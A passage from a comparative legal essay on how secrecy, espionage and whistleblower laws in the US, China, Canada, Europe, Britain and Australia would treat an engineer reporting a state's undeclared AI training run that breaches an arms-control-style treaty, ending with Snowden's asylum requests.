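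The proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in 2025 with support from both parties, would go further. It was apparently still a bill in late 2026. Bullock and Arnold (2025) explain in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* that it would cover reports of "substantial and specific" dangers to public safety, public health or national security, even if the company had broken no law. Employees could not sign these rights away. The bill would protect reports made within the company or to the appropriate government officials, but not reports to the media or watchdog groups.

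Bullock and Arnold make a good case for the bill as a check on companies. The bill would do less in a state-run AI programme, because it deals with retaliation by employers, not criminal liability for disclosing secrets. The engineer could win back her job under such a law and still go to prison for reporting to the wrong official.

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, took effect in January 2026. It protects certain employees of companies that develop the most advanced AI models when they report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the act itself. Under the act, catastrophic risks include a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over a billion dollars in damage. Employees may report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with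 power to investigate.

The protection covers only employees whose work involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who only keeps a training run going might not qualify. The definition of catastrophic risk also excludes lawful activity of the federal government. The engineer could argue that a training run that breaches a treaty is unlawful, but a court might decide that the treaty had no direct effect in American law.

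California's SB 53 lists the state attorney general as a recipient of reports, but that does not entitle the office to receive federal defence information. If the engineer sent classified details there, she could break the Espionage Act even while following SB 53.

### The engineer's choices under American law

Suppose the engineer works for an American intelligence agency and has found the undeclared data centre. Reporting to the inspector general would be her safest choice, and she would commit no crime by using the secure procedure. It is less certain that her report would reach Congress. An AI training run might not count as an "intelligence activity", even if an intelligence agency paid for it, and the Justice Department could argue, as it did about another complaint in 2019, that hers fell outside the statute. If the project belonged to another part of government, different whistleblower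 laws would apply, but she could still take classified information to an inspector general.

She would also need to explain why the violation was more than a policy disagreement. Article VI of the Constitution supports her case because it makes ratified treaties part of the supreme law of the land, but the government might reply that this treaty took effect inside the United States only through further legislation. She would be wise to describe the undeclared data centre as both a violation of law and a serious problem or deficiency. If officials had told Congress that the country was complying, she should report that too.

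Going to Congress is lawful if she follows the procedure. Sending the details to a sympathetic member's ordinary office is much riskier, because that office may have no staff with clearance and no secure way to receive them. Section 798 allows disclosure of information about codes and interception to a congressional committee "upon lawful demand", so she would be better protected if the committee formally requested the information than if she volunteered it. Once a member has the information, the Constitution protects what that member says in Congress. In 1971 Senator Mike Gravel read parts of Ellsberg's secret study into the record of a subcommittee, and the Supreme Court later held that he could not be prosecuted for it. As in Germany, disclosure by a legislator in the legislature may be the safest way for treaty partners to learn of a violation, but it requires an unusually determined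 legislator.

If she went to the press, section 793(d) would apply, with up to ten years in prison for each count. Executive Order 13526, signed in 2009, forbids officials to classify information in order to conceal violations of law. This resembles Russia's Article 7 but would help her less than it appears to. Officials could say they classified the data centre to protect a military capability, not to hide the breach. Even if she proved them wrong, the Espionage Act protects defence information that isn't properly classified. American law has no equivalent of Germany's exemption for illegal secrets.

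A report to the treaty body would carry the same risk under section 793 and possibly a greater one under section 794. The body's inspectors would include foreign citizens and would probably pass her report to member governments, which the words "directly or indirectly" in section 794 could cover. She could argue that helping to enforce a treaty her country had joined was not bad faith. The prosecution would answer that she knew foreign nations would benefit. The Supreme Court's 1941 decision did not distinguish between friendly and hostile nations.

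Congress could remove much of this danger when it approved the treaty. According to Russell's opinion in Morison's case, Senator Lee Overman explained during the Senate debate on the Espionage Act that whether a person is "entitled to receive" information depends on other statutes and regulations. A law carrying out the AI treaty could therefore name the treaty's inspectors as entitled to receive reports of suspected violations. The engineer would then have a strong defence under section 793, but Congress would need to amend section 794 separately to protect her from the more serious charge.

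## China's laws on state secrets and espionage

Chinese courts rely on a certificate from the government's secrets administration, which can declare something a state secret after the arrest. In an American leak trial, by contrast, the jury decides whether the information concerned national defence. Chinese law has no exemption for secrets that conceal unlawful conduct, and the most serious charges can lead to a death sentence.

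### How information becomes secret

China's basic secrecy statute dates from 1988, and the legislature last revised it in February 2024. The National People's Congress Standing Committee's *Law of the People's Republic of China on Guarding State Secrets* (2024) covers matters that are vital to national security and interests and that only a limited group of people may know. Its list of subjects includes defence, diplomacy, the economy, and science and technology, and the secrets administration can add others. A political party's secrets also count as state secrets if leaking them could harm national security or interests.

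Officials give each secret one of three levels, based on the harm a leak would cause: extremely serious harm for top secret information, serious harm for secret, and some harm for confidential. Under Article 20 of the law, secrecy normally lasts at most 30 years for top secret information, 20 for secret, and 10 for confidential.

The employee handling a matter proposes its classification level, and a designated official in the same organisation approves it. Both must follow a catalogue of secret subjects for their field. These catalogues circulate only among the organisations concerned, and the secrets administration's *Provisions on Classifying State Secrets* (2025) allow a catalogue itself to be secret. Alexander Nikitin's argument that no valid list of secrets had been published would therefore probably fail in a Chinese court.

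The catalogues may not cover new technologies. In that case, under the *Implementing Regulations* (2024), the organisation sets a provisional secrecy level and must refer the matter within ten working days to the secrets administration, which has another ten to decide. Facts that are harmless separately can also become secret when combined. The 2025 provisions require organisations to protect combined data that reach "a certain precision or scale", even if no catalogue mentions them.

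The 2024 revision also added "work secrets" to the law. These are matters arising in an organisation's official work that are not state secrets but would have some adverse effect if disclosed. Central government bodies define them for their own fields, and staff who leak them face discipline in serious cases. The category mainly affects people in official posts, who are left with little internal information they can safely discuss.

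The 2025 provisions list what officials may not classify, including anything the public needs to know, anything already lawfully public, and anything that laws, regulations or state rules require officials to publish. Unlawful conduct is not on the list, although Russia's secrecy law and an American executive order both restrict its classification. Officials who classify something wrongly face criticism, or discipline if the consequences are serious. These penalties may make officials more careful, but they give no defence to a person who has already disclosed the information.

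### Penalties for supplying secrets abroad

Article 111 of the Criminal Law punishes anyone who steals, buys or illegally supplies state secrets or "intelligence" for an organisation or person overseas. It requires neither payment nor a wish to harm China. The Supreme People's Court's *Interpretations of Certain Issues*, which took effect in January 2001, defines intelligence as matters that involve national security and interests and are not public, or should not be, according to a partial translation by the Congressional-Executive Commission on China. Article 111 can therefore cover a fact that nobody has classified, much like the British rule on protected information.

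The sentence depends largely on how many items the person supplied and at what level:

| Material supplied overseas | Sentence under Article 111 |
|---|---|
| A confidential item, or intelligence | Up to five years, or a lighter penalty |
| One secret item, or three or more confidential items | Five to ten years |
| One top secret item, or three or more secret items | Ten years to life |

Serious damage to national security can move a case into a higher sentencing range. Article 113 allows the death penalty where the harm is particularly grave and the circumstances are particularly bad.

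Article 110 punishes people who join an espionage organisation or accept tasks from one. The sentence is ten years to life, or three to ten years in less serious cases, and Article 113 again allows the death penalty. The 2017 implementing rules for an earlier version of the Counter-Espionage Law let the state security authorities decide which bodies are espionage organisations.

Article 398 is milder, punishing officials who leak state secrets, deliberately or through negligence, with up to three years in prison, or three to seven in especially serious cases. Courts can also apply it to people who are not officials. According to the 2001 interpretation, Article 398 covers people who publish state secrets online, while Article 111 covers those who send them to a recipient overseas.

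On paper, publishing a top secret document on a Chinese website carries at most seven years in prison, while emailing it to one foreign editor carries at least ten. In practice, few informants could benefit from the lower maximum, because Chinese internet companies must stop the spread of suspected secrets, keep the records and report the matter to the authorities. An informant who wants the information to stay online will probably need a foreign publisher, and contact with one exposes the informant to Article 111.

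### Whether a treaty body is an overseas organisation

The *Counter-Espionage Law* (2023) defines espionage more widely than the Criminal Law does. Besides state secrets and intelligence, it covers "other documents, data, materials or items" that relate to national security and interests. The recipient can be any overseas institution, organisation or individual, not only a spy agency. If the conduct falls short of a crime, the state security authorities can detain a person for up to 15 days and impose a fine, normally of up to 50,000 yuan. They can therefore punish people whose information would not support a criminal conviction, even though the wider definition leaves Article 111 unchanged.

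Neither law makes an exception for international organisations that China has joined. A treaty body based in Vienna or The Hague would almost certainly count as an overseas organisation. Reporting to its Beijing office instead would not help an informant, because the 2017 rules also treat the Chinese branches of overseas organisations as overseas.

The best counter-argument depends on the word "illegally" in Article 111. Chinese law allows state secrets to go to overseas organisations in some circumstances. The 2024 regulations require a review and a confidentiality agreement first, which is presumably how a ministry could send a treaty body a classified declaration. But this procedure is for government bodies and other organisations that handle secrets, not for an employee who wants to tell the inspectors that the ministry's declaration was false.

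When it approves a treaty, China's legislature could make it lawful for individuals to report to the treaty's inspectors. Without such a rule, an informant would have to persuade a court that the treaty itself authorised the report. China's constitution does not specify whether treaties take direct effect in domestic courts, and a judge in a state security case would have little reason to risk ruling that they do.

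### Certificates and closed trials

Investigators or judges who need to know whether something is a state secret, and at what level, ask the national or provincial secrets administration. It normally has 30 days to answer and can extend this by another 30. It can also certify that something is intelligence, and under the Counter-Espionage Law it organises the assessment of the harm. The regulations do not provide for requests from the defendant. An organisation that disagrees with a classification can appeal as far as the national administration, but the regulations do not give individual employees this right.

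Judges may know little about missile design, so it makes some sense to ask specialists. But the certificate often determines both guilt and the length of the sentence, and it comes from the administration that helps write the catalogues and is responsible for preventing leaks.

Chinese authorities can certify information as a state secret after someone has shared it, because it need not have carried a secrecy mark. Under the 2001 interpretation, a person can be convicted over unmarked information if they knew, or should have known, that it concerned national security and interests. In 2010, a Beijing court sentenced the American geologist Xue Feng to eight years in prison for helping a consultancy buy a database on Chinese oil wells. His defenders said that officials had classified the data only after the purchase. Although his case involved a commercial deal, the authorities could use the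 same method against a whistleblower.

Under the Criminal Procedure Law of 2018, courts hear cases involving state secrets behind closed doors. People suspected of endangering national security, which includes the crimes in Articles 110 and 111 of the Criminal Law, may choose a lawyer but need the investigators' permission to meet that lawyer during the investigation. The police can also hold these suspects for up to six months in a place the police choose, outside the ordinary detention system.

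### Shi Tao, Gao Yu and Jiang Yanyong

Shi Tao worked for a business newspaper in Hunan province. In April 2004, his editors briefed the staff on a Communist Party directive about the coming 15th anniversary of the Tiananmen Square killings. He emailed his notes to a pro-democracy website in New York, which published them under a pseudonym. Yahoo gave the authorities account records that helped identify him. Shortly before his trial, officials suspended his lawyer's licence, and another lawyer had to take over.

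The secrets administration certified the directive as top secret. In April 2005, a court in Changsha sentenced Shi to ten years under Article 111, the minimum for a single top secret item. He served more than eight years. The secrecy rules at the time were even broader than today's. Under the *Measures for the Implementation of the Law on the Protection of State Secrets*, as translated by the Congressional-Executive Commission on China, a matter could be secret if its disclosure would affect social stability or harm China's political interests abroad. A report that China was breaking a treaty would easily have met that test.

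Gao Yu, a 70-year-old journalist, was arrested in 2014. Prosecutors accused her of sending a Party directive to a Chinese-language publisher overseas. The directive, known as Document Number Nine, warned officials against ideas such as constitutional democracy and a free press. State television broadcast her confession. She later withdrew it and said she had confessed out of fear for her son, whom the police had also detained. The publisher denied that she was his source. A Beijing court tried her in private and, in April 2015, sentenced her to seven years in prison. An appeal court reduced the sentence to five years that November, and the authorities let her serve the rest outside prison because of her health.

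Shi acted to inform the public, and Gao was accused of a similar act. Neither directive concerned a weapon or a treaty, and publishing them mainly caused political embarrassment. If this can bring a sentence of seven or ten years, disclosing proof of a hidden military programme would presumably bring a heavier one.

The authorities do not prosecute every such disclosure, however. In April 2003, the retired military surgeon Jiang Yanyong told journalists that Beijing's hospitals had far more SARS cases than the health minister had admitted. Within weeks the minister and Beijing's mayor lost their posts, and Jiang was not charged. He had exposed a public danger that the leadership soon decided to acknowledge. The army detained him for several weeks in 2004, after he asked the leadership to reassess the Tiananmen killings.

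### Sales of secrets and the official case for the law

Most of the cases the Chinese government publicises involve people who sold secrets for money. In March 2025, the Ministry of State Security announced a death sentence for a former assistant engineer at a research institute, surnamed Liu. The state newspaper Global Times reported in *Researcher sentenced to death for selling state secrets after resignation* (2025) that he resented being passed over for promotion, copied a large amount of secret material and sold it to foreign spy agencies. The BBC's *Ex-researcher sentenced to death for spying, China says* notes that the ministry named neither the institute nor the buyers.

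In November 2026, the authorities announced that an official surnamed Ma had also received a death sentence. He had met foreign agents overseas and used a special laptop to send them confidential material for more than a million yuan, according to The Straits Times' *China sentences official to death for spying for foreign power* (2026). Another official, who had lost money on cryptocurrency, advertised online for part-time work and mentioned his government job. A buyer contacted him, and he later received a life sentence (The Record's *Chinese official ruined by crypto investments gets life in prison for selling*).

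None of these men resembles Shi Tao, and any government would punish what they are said to have done, though many would not execute them. But the accounts come from the authorities who investigate spying and protect secrets, and Chinese courts typically publish nothing about state security cases, according to the Associated Press' *China sentences an official to death for spying and leaking national secrets* (2026). If one of the people described as a seller had instead reported a violation, outsiders could not know.

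The government defends the 2024 revision mainly as a response to technology. An official told China Daily, in *State secrets law revised to handle online leaks* (2024), that managing state secrets had become "increasingly difficult" as digital technology spread. Geopolitechs' commentary *Will China's revised State Secrets Law add risks for foreign businesses?* largely supports this explanation. It compares the new text with the 2010 version and finds that most of the changes keep the law up to date with technology. The revision also requires organisations to review their secrets every year, while the old law required only regular reviews. Officials say the annual reviews make information easier to use.

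Another official reason is political. The revised law states that the Communist Party leads all secrecy work, and an explanation republished by the Mengcheng County Government (2024) calls this a principle that secrecy work must uphold. The Party therefore directs both the protection of secrets and the government whose violations an informant might want to report.

### Reporting inside the state

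Article 41 of China's constitution gives citizens the right to report officials who break the law and forbids retaliation for doing so. Supervisory commissions, which share staff and offices with the Party's discipline inspectors, investigate misconduct by public employees. Article 254 of the Criminal Law provides up to seven years in prison for officials who abuse their power to retaliate against people who complain. The Counter-Espionage Law also allows complaints about the state security authorities.

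An employee could also report to the secrets administration that officials had wrongly classified something. The administration must have improper classifications corrected, and it accepts reports from citizens about breaches of the secrecy rules. Reporting there would at least bring the matter before someone outside the organisation. But the administration would consider only whether the classification was correct, and a breach of a treaty can be correctly classified under Chinese law.

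An employee must also be careful about what a complaint contains. Under rules on leak cases in force since 2018, a secret is leaked if it reaches anyone who should not know it. That might include a senior official with no need to know. The safest course would be to report that a serious violation had occurred and where the records were, and leave investigators to obtain them under their own powers.

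These channels probably work best against officials who disobey the leadership, such as a local manager who hides an accident or steals from a budget. The leadership controls the supervisory commissions, so the commissions are unlikely to act on a violation that the leadership ordered.

The state is more generous to people who report foreign spies. In June 2026 the Ministry of State Security described a defence employee surnamed Zhang who had revealed details of Chinese research projects as a paid consultant for a foreign company. He rejected an attempt to recruit him and reported it, and the authorities did not hold him liable, according to the Global Times' *Defense industry employee spared from prosecution after voluntarily reporting foreign spy recruitment* (2026). Chinese law therefore allows leniency toward someone who has given information to foreigners, provided that the person then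 helps the state.

### The engineer's choices under Chinese law

If the engineer works in China's state-run AI programme, the undeclared training run would fit the law's categories for defence or for science and technology, so officials have probably classified it already. If they have not, they could have it certified as a state secret after her arrest. Her estimate of the run's size might also be secret, even if she worked it out by combining non-secret information about chip deliveries and electricity bills.

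Her legal risk would be lowest if she told a superior who already knew about the project, or complained to a supervisory commission without giving details. Neither seems likely to stop a programme that the leadership approved. If she sent the treaty body a single top secret document, her sentence would start at ten years in prison. A report to a foreign government would fall under the same article, and if she accepted tasks from that government's intelligence service, prosecutors could add a charge under Article 110. Her wish to make China keep its word might persuade a judge to be lenient, but it would not be a defence.

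If she wanted to leave China before reporting the violation, she would need approval, as staff with access to secrets do for travel abroad. Her employer's personnel and secrecy offices give their opinion on each request, and those offices may answer to the people whose violation she wants to report. If she resigned, the rules would still restrict her travel during a cooling-off period, and her duty of secrecy would continue after it ended. The South China Morning Post reports that a man surnamed Feng received six years for leaking secrets after he retired from a state-owned company. The state security authorities can also temporarily bar any citizen from leaving the country if they think the departure could endanger national security.

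If the engineer did get permission to attend a conference abroad, carrying documents would be a serious mistake. Lee reported in *Researcher Who Leaked Chinese Military Secrets Abroad Arrested* that the defence researcher Zhang Jiange was caught at an airport with confidential research material in his bag and was sentenced to 15 years in prison. Chinese officials said he had meant to sell it. She would be safer relying on her memory, but Article 111 would still apply to whatever she told the inspectors, and she could be prosecuted if she went home.

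## Public-interest defences in Canada, Europe and Australia

A Chinese court might shorten the engineer's sentence because she wanted her country to keep its word, but it would still convict her. A Canadian court could, in theory, acquit her, because Canada has the public-interest defence that Germany's treason provisions lack. When a European government punishes an informant, the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg also weighs the disclosure's public benefit against its harm. British judges have ruled that their secrecy law contains no public-interest defence, and an Australian judge rejected an army lawyer's argument that his oath of service gave him a similar one.

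### Canada's section 15

Canada's public-interest defence is in section 15 of the *Foreign Interference and Security of Information Act*, known until 2024 as the Security of Information Act. The defence applies to people "permanently bound to secrecy", mainly intelligence staff and others whom a senior official has designated in writing. They face up to 14 years in prison for disclosing "special operational information", which includes covert sources, intelligence methods, war plans and the military advantages of the Canadian Forces. A lesser offence, with a maximum of just under five years, covers information that would be special operational information if it were true, so prosecutors can use it without confirming that the secret is real.

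If the engineer worked for Canada and faced either charge, she would have to establish four things:

1. Her purpose was to disclose an offence under an act of Canada's Parliament. She must have reasonably believed that someone else had committed it, was committing it or was about to commit it while working for the government.
2. Before the disclosure, she took her concern and all the relevant information she had to her deputy head, usually the top civil servant in the department. If that was not reasonably practical, she went to the Deputy Attorney General.
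3. If she received no response within a reasonable time, she went to the National Security and Intelligence Review Agency, an independent watchdog, and again received none.
4. The public interest in disclosure outweighed the public interest in secrecy.

For the last step, the judge must consider how serious the offence was, how much harm the disclosure caused or risked, and whether the discloser revealed more than she needed to. The judge must also consider the alternatives she tried, the public interest she meant to serve, her grounds for believing that disclosure would serve it, and any urgency.

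She cannot make up for a missed report by showing that the disclosure did great good. The Office of the CSE Commissioner's *Public Interest Defence*, guidance from a former watchdog for Canada's electronic intelligence agency, warned that anyone who skipped the required steps would lose the defence. The third step is also oddly worded. If the deputy head replies that nothing is wrong, she seems to have met the requirement. But if the deputy head never answers and the review agency replies that nothing is wrong, the text appears to bar the defence.

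The only exception to the duty to report first is for a disclosure that was necessary to avoid death or grievous bodily harm. This exception would fit a laboratory about to release a toxic gas much better than a training run that might produce a dangerous model. The engineer would have to show that disclosure was necessary to prevent the harm, which is difficult when experts disagree about how likely the harm is. She would still have to prove that she was exposing an offence and that the balance of interests favoured her.

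### A treaty breach that is not a crime

The first step is the greatest obstacle for someone reporting a treaty violation, because breaking a treaty is not in itself an offence under an act of Parliament. The outcome depends on how Canada has put the treaty into domestic law. Its statute on the Chemical Weapons Convention makes it a crime to develop or produce chemical weapons, so an official who exposed a secret nerve agent programme could pass the first step. If Parliament approved an AI treaty without making it a crime to exceed the computing limit, the engineer could not pass it by showing that the limit had been exceeded, however serious the breach. She might instead argue that officials who lied about the data centre had committed a breach of trust, which is a crime in Canada, but she would need evidence about the officials as well as the computers.

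The defence also covers too few charges. The Canadian news site The Hub points out that most leaks involve ordinary secret documents rather than special operational information. Prosecutors would charge those leaks under section 4 of the act, where the defence is not available. The law can therefore protect an insider better for revealing a highly sensitive secret than for revealing a lesser one.

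Section 15 also does not apply to the offences of giving secrets to a "foreign entity", which carry a maximum sentence of life imprisonment. The act defines that term to include a group or association of foreign powers. A prosecutor could argue that a treaty body is such a group, although Canada would also be a member. The engineer would have a stronger legal position if she went to a Canadian newspaper, even though publication would inform every foreign government.

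No Canadian court appears to have acquitted anyone under section 15, though prosecutions under the act are rare. The best-known defendant, Cameron Ortis, was an intelligence official in the Royal Canadian Mounted Police. A jury convicted him in 2023 of sending secret information to people under police investigation. He said he had the authority to do so, which is a different defence. He has since received day parole (Bronskill, 2026, *Ex-RCMP intelligence official convicted in secrets case has been granted day parole*). The section 15 defence may still be useful, since the required reports may have settled some complaints quietly, but no lawyer could tell the engineer how a judge would apply it.

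### The Strasbourg test

Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects freedom of expression, and the European Court of Human Rights has ruled on how far it covers informants. The leading case began in Moldova in 2003, when Iacob Guja, who ran the press office of the Prosecutor General, gave a newspaper two letters. They suggested that a senior politician, Vadim Mişin, had put pressure on prosecutors handling a case against police officers. Guja lost his job after the newspaper published an article about the letters. In *Guja v Moldova* (2008), the court held that his dismissal violated Article 10.

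They weighed the public's interest in the information against the loyalty and discretion that an employee owes, as Yurttaguel (2024) explains, and used six criteria to do so. The court refined these in 2023. Voorhoof (2023), in *Case Law Strasbourg Halet v Luxembourg*, lists them in their present order:

- whether the informant had another way to report the matter, with the internal hierarchy being the best one in principle;
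- whether the information was authentic;
- whether the informant acted in good faith;
- how far the public had an interest in the information;
- how much harm the disclosure did;
- how severe the punishment was.

The 2023 case concerned Raphaël Halet, who worked for the accounting firm PwC in Luxembourg. He gave a journalist 14 tax returns of multinational companies and two covering letters, according to the Finnish Bar Association's notice *EIT:n suuri jaosto* (2023). Luxembourg's courts fined him 1,000 euros. The Strasbourg judges held by twelve votes to five that even this small fine violated his rights.

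Although the companies' tax arrangements were legal, the court accepted that the public can have an interest in conduct that is lawful but reprehensible, or that raises a serious public controversy. This would help the engineer greatly, because in Strasbourg she could rely on the breach of the treaty itself, whereas in Canada her defence fails if the hidden training run is not a crime.

But the test is hard to apply in advance. The European Court of Human Rights' *Halet v. Luxembourg* (2023) neither gives a general definition of a whistleblower nor ranks the six criteria. Verfassungsblog's *New Wine in Old Bottles* (2023) argued that the judgment still fell short for whistleblowers. The uncertainty matters even more to an insider risking years in prison than it did to Halet. Judges could also treat harm to national defence as far more serious than harm to an accounting firm's reputation.

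### An intelligence officer who won

The court applied the test to state secrets in the case of Constantin Bucur, who worked in the telephone surveillance department of the Romanian Intelligence Service. He noticed that colleagues were recording journalists and politicians and leaving gaps in the paperwork, and his superiors rebuked him for raising it. A member of the parliamentary committee that supervised the service then advised him to go public, because the committee's chairman was close to the service's director. In May 1996 Bucur held a press conference and released some of the recordings. A military court gave him a suspended two-year sentence.

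In *Bucur et Toma c. Roumanie* (2013), the European Court of Human Rights held that Bucur's conviction violated Article 10. It concluded that the official channels could not have worked in practice. It also found his trial unfair, because the Romanian courts had never examined whether the material deserved its classification. Unlike Pasko, who lost in Strasbourg over notes about a naval exercise, Bucur had been convicted for disclosing the evidence of wrongdoing itself.

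The engineer could use both findings. If the officials who ordered the undeclared run also controlled the complaints process, she would not have to treat that process as effective. Her government also could not rely on a secrecy stamp alone.

But the victory came almost 17 years after the press conference. Romania refused to give the Strasbourg judges some of the documents because they were state secrets, as the human rights group APADOR-CH reported in *România plătește la CEDO telefoanele ascultate în țară*. The court found that this refusal was a further violation, but it could not seize the files and had no power over the surveillance itself. The European Implementation Network's *Government surveillance in Romania* describes the country's reforms as still incomplete. A government that hides a training run from inspectors could also withhold its files from judges, and the run would be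 over long before they ruled.

### Britain and the European Union

David Shayler, a former officer of Britain's domestic security service, MI5, gave documents to a national newspaper in 1997. He left for France, which refused to extradite him, and returned voluntarily in August 2000, according to CaseMine. Prosecutors charged him under the Official Secrets Act 1989, which forbids intelligence staff to disclose anything about their work without authority, even if the disclosure does no damage. In a statement quoted in *R v David Michael Shayler*, he said everything he had disclosed was in the public and national interest.

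In 2002 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled that David Shayler, a former MI5 officer, could not defend his disclosures as being in the public interest. The judges accepted that the ban on unauthorised disclosures restricted free speech but held that it was proportionate, because it was not absolute. Shayler could have reported crimes to the police or the Director of Public Prosecutions, and taken other concerns to ministers or a staff counsellor. He could also have asked permission to publish and challenged a refusal in court. He later received a six-month prison sentence.

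The judges were right that Shayler had not properly tried these routes. But they assumed the routes would work, whereas the Strasbourg court looked at whether the routes open to Bucur did. British courts must take Strasbourg judgments into account, so an insider who had tried every authorised recipient and been ignored would have a better argument today than Shayler had, though the ruling in his case still stands.

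The Law Commission, the official body that recommends law reform in England and Wales, proposed a public-interest defence for anyone charged under the 1989 act in *Protection of Official Data* (2020). It also proposed an independent commissioner to investigate concerns about wrongdoing. The same package would also have helped prosecutors by removing the need to prove that a public servant's leak caused damage. Parliament replaced the older espionage laws in 2023 but left the 1989 act in force without the proposed defence.

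The European Union's 2019 Whistleblower Directive does nothing to fill this gap. It protects people who report breaches of EU law in fields such as product safety and the environment, and forbids employers to retaliate. But Article 3 leaves national security to the member states and their rules on classified information unchanged. The AI Act extends the directive to people who report breaches of that act, but the act exempts AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. These rules could give substantial protection to an engineer at a commercial laboratory but almost none to one in a classified programme.

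### David McBride's duty to the public

David McBride was a lawyer in the Australian army who served twice in Afghanistan. From 2014 he took home 235 military documents, 207 of them classified secret, and gave many to journalists. In 2017 the Australian Broadcasting Corporation (ABC) used his material for reports on possible unlawful killings by Australian special forces. A military inquiry later found credible information about 39 such killings.

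McBride himself had complained of almost the opposite. According to the Supreme Court of the Australian Capital Territory's judgment in *R v McBride (No 4)* (2024), he argued in a submission to the Inspector General of the Australian Defence Force that commanders were putting soldiers through baseless murder investigations to protect the army's image. An officer explained how he could have the complaint treated as a disclosure under Australia's whistleblower law, but McBride declined. He gave his files to two journalists before the Inspector General's inquiry had finished. The inquiry upheld his criticism of some search warrants and found that many of his other claims could not be substantiated.

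The charge of communicating military information applied only if McBride had acted outside his official duty. He argued that his oath of service gave him a duty to act in the public interest, even against orders. Justice David Mossop rejected this in November 2023, ruling that neither the oath nor a soldier's duty included such an obligation. McBride then pleaded guilty, and in May 2024 Mossop sentenced him to five years and eight months in prison.

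An opinion article, Pearls and Irritations' *David McBride and our retreat from the lessons of Nuremberg*, objected that soldiers may not excuse war crimes by saying they followed orders, yet must obey an order to conceal them. That is a fair criticism of the law, but it fits McBride's own case less well because he had not set out to expose war crimes. The Court of Appeal made the same point when it dismissed his appeal, according to AAP's *War crime whistleblower waits on prison appeal verdict*. On 9 October 2025 the High Court of Australia refused him permission to appeal further, giving one sentence of reasons (*McBride v The King*, 2025). He left prison on parole in August 2026 and must serve the rest of his sentence under supervision (AAP's *Whistleblower David McBride walks free from prison*).

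McBride might well have lost in Canada too, because section 15 requires the informant to have acted to expose a crime, and the Australian police had told him that his complaint disclosed none. The public learned something important from his documents, but it was not what he had meant to reveal. Any test that depends on the informant's purpose will work badly in such a case.

### The Tshwane Principles

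Motive matters much less under the Tshwane Principles of 2013, the fullest proposed standard for secrecy law, which 22 organisations drafted in consultation with more than 500 experts. The Principles would protect officials who disclose many kinds of wrongdoing, including crimes, human rights violations, dangers to public safety, abuse of office and the deliberate concealment of any of these. An official needs reasonable grounds for believing the information, but their motive is irrelevant unless they know the information is false.

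Officials would normally first report inside their organisation or to an independent oversight body. They could go public if that body failed to act effectively, if they reasonably feared retaliation or the destruction of evidence, or if life, health or safety was in serious and imminent danger. They would have to disclose only what was reasonably necessary, and reasonably believe that the public benefit outweighed the harm.

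Breaking a treaty is not on the list as such, but the engineer could argue that the undeclared training run endangered public safety. As a fallback, the Principles call on governments to give a public-interest defence to any official whose disclosure falls outside the list, using factors much like those in section 15. Unlike the section 15 defence, this one does not require the hidden conduct to be a crime. The Principles also state that no government should keep secret that it has or is acquiring weapons of mass destruction, although it may protect technical details. That rule would have covered much of what Vanunu revealed about Dimona.

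The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, a body of legislators from its member states, endorsed the Principles in 2013, though this did not make them binding.

### Who should judge the harm

Governments object that a person who sees only part of a programme cannot judge what harm a disclosure will do. Forcese (2018) gives the ordinary case for secrecy, which is that a country's safety can depend on hiding its weapons, troop numbers, intelligence sources and weak points from its enemies. The engineer might not know that a photograph of the data centre also reveals how the army protects its communications. McBride's conduct supports the objection. Mossop found that he had become unable to accept that he might be wrong. The secret documents sat in plastic tubs in McBride's living-room cupboard while strangers walked through the house, which was for sale.

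Under a public-interest defence, a court, not the informant, decides whether the disclosure was justified. The government can present evidence, and an informant who was wrong about the harm can go to prison. Without the defence, the decision rests with officials, who may be hiding their own violation. Forcese also notes that secrecy can create more dangers than it prevents.

The objection is even weaker when the secret is a breach of a treaty. By joining the treaty, the government accepted that the other parties were entitled to know whether it complied, so a court should not count their learning of the breach as harm. A court could still count the loss of technical secrets, so the engineer would be wise to disclose where the data centre is and how large the training run is, but not how the model works.

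The government's best remaining argument is that a trial comes too late, because nobody can take back a disclosed secret if a judge decides it should have been kept. This is a good reason to let insiders go first to an independent investigator, like the commissioner the Law Commission proposed. To help the engineer, that commissioner would also need the power to tell the treaty body what the investigation found.

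## Edward Snowden and the limits of asylum

An informant whom the courts at home will not acquit can seek asylum, which is protection that a state gives to foreigners who face persecution in their own country. Edward Snowden, a contractor for America's National Security Agency, sought it in June 2013, after he gave journalists secret documents about the agency's surveillance of people in the United States and abroad. Although he was not reporting a breach of an arms treaty, his case shows what an informant accused of disclosing state secrets can expect from other governments, because many of them answered his requests in public.

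### The answers from 21 countries

The United States charged Snowden with theft of government property and offences under the Espionage Act, and revoked his passport on 22 June. He flew from Hong Kong to Moscow the next day. He apparently planned to fly on to Venezuela via Cuba, according to The Moscow Times' *No Death Penalty for Snowden if Convicted, U.S. Says*. Without a valid passport, he got no further than the transit zone of Sheremetyevo airport, where he stayed for more than five weeks.

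On 30 June Sarah Harrison, a legal adviser from WikiLeaks, handed a set of asylum requests to the Russian consulate at the airport, as WGBH's *Snowden Seeks Asylum In 20-Plus Nations, Gives Up On Russia* (2013) reported. Williams, in *Edward Snowden's asylum requests*, recorded how the 21 countries known to have received one responded:

| Response | Countries |
|---|---|
| Applicants must already be on the territory | Austria, Finland, Iceland, Ireland, Netherlands, Norway, Spain, Switzerland |
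| Refused, openly or in effect | Brazil, China, France, Germany, India, Italy, Poland |
| Offered asylum | Bolivia, Venezuela, and Nicaragua "if the circumstances permit it" |
| Would consider a request if he reached the country or one of its embassies | Ecuador |
| No answer | Cuba |
| Let him in, after first setting conditions | Russia |

Norway and Ireland had also relied on the rule about territory when they turned down Mordechai Vanunu. The rule is practical because a government that took applications from anywhere could face many that it had no good way to investigate. It also spares governments from deciding awkward cases. But governments can make exceptions. A French foreign ministry spokesman, quoted in Avrupa Times' *Edward Snowden applies for asylum in 20 countries* (2013), said that France sometimes issues a temporary document so that a person can travel there and apply.

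The Latin American offers did not help Snowden because he could not reach the countries that made them. Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, had just been in Moscow and left without him. France and Portugal closed their airspace to the plane carrying Bolivia's president, Evo Morales, home from Moscow because of a rumour that Snowden was on board. The plane had to land in Vienna, and Bolivia's foreign minister said Snowden was not on it.

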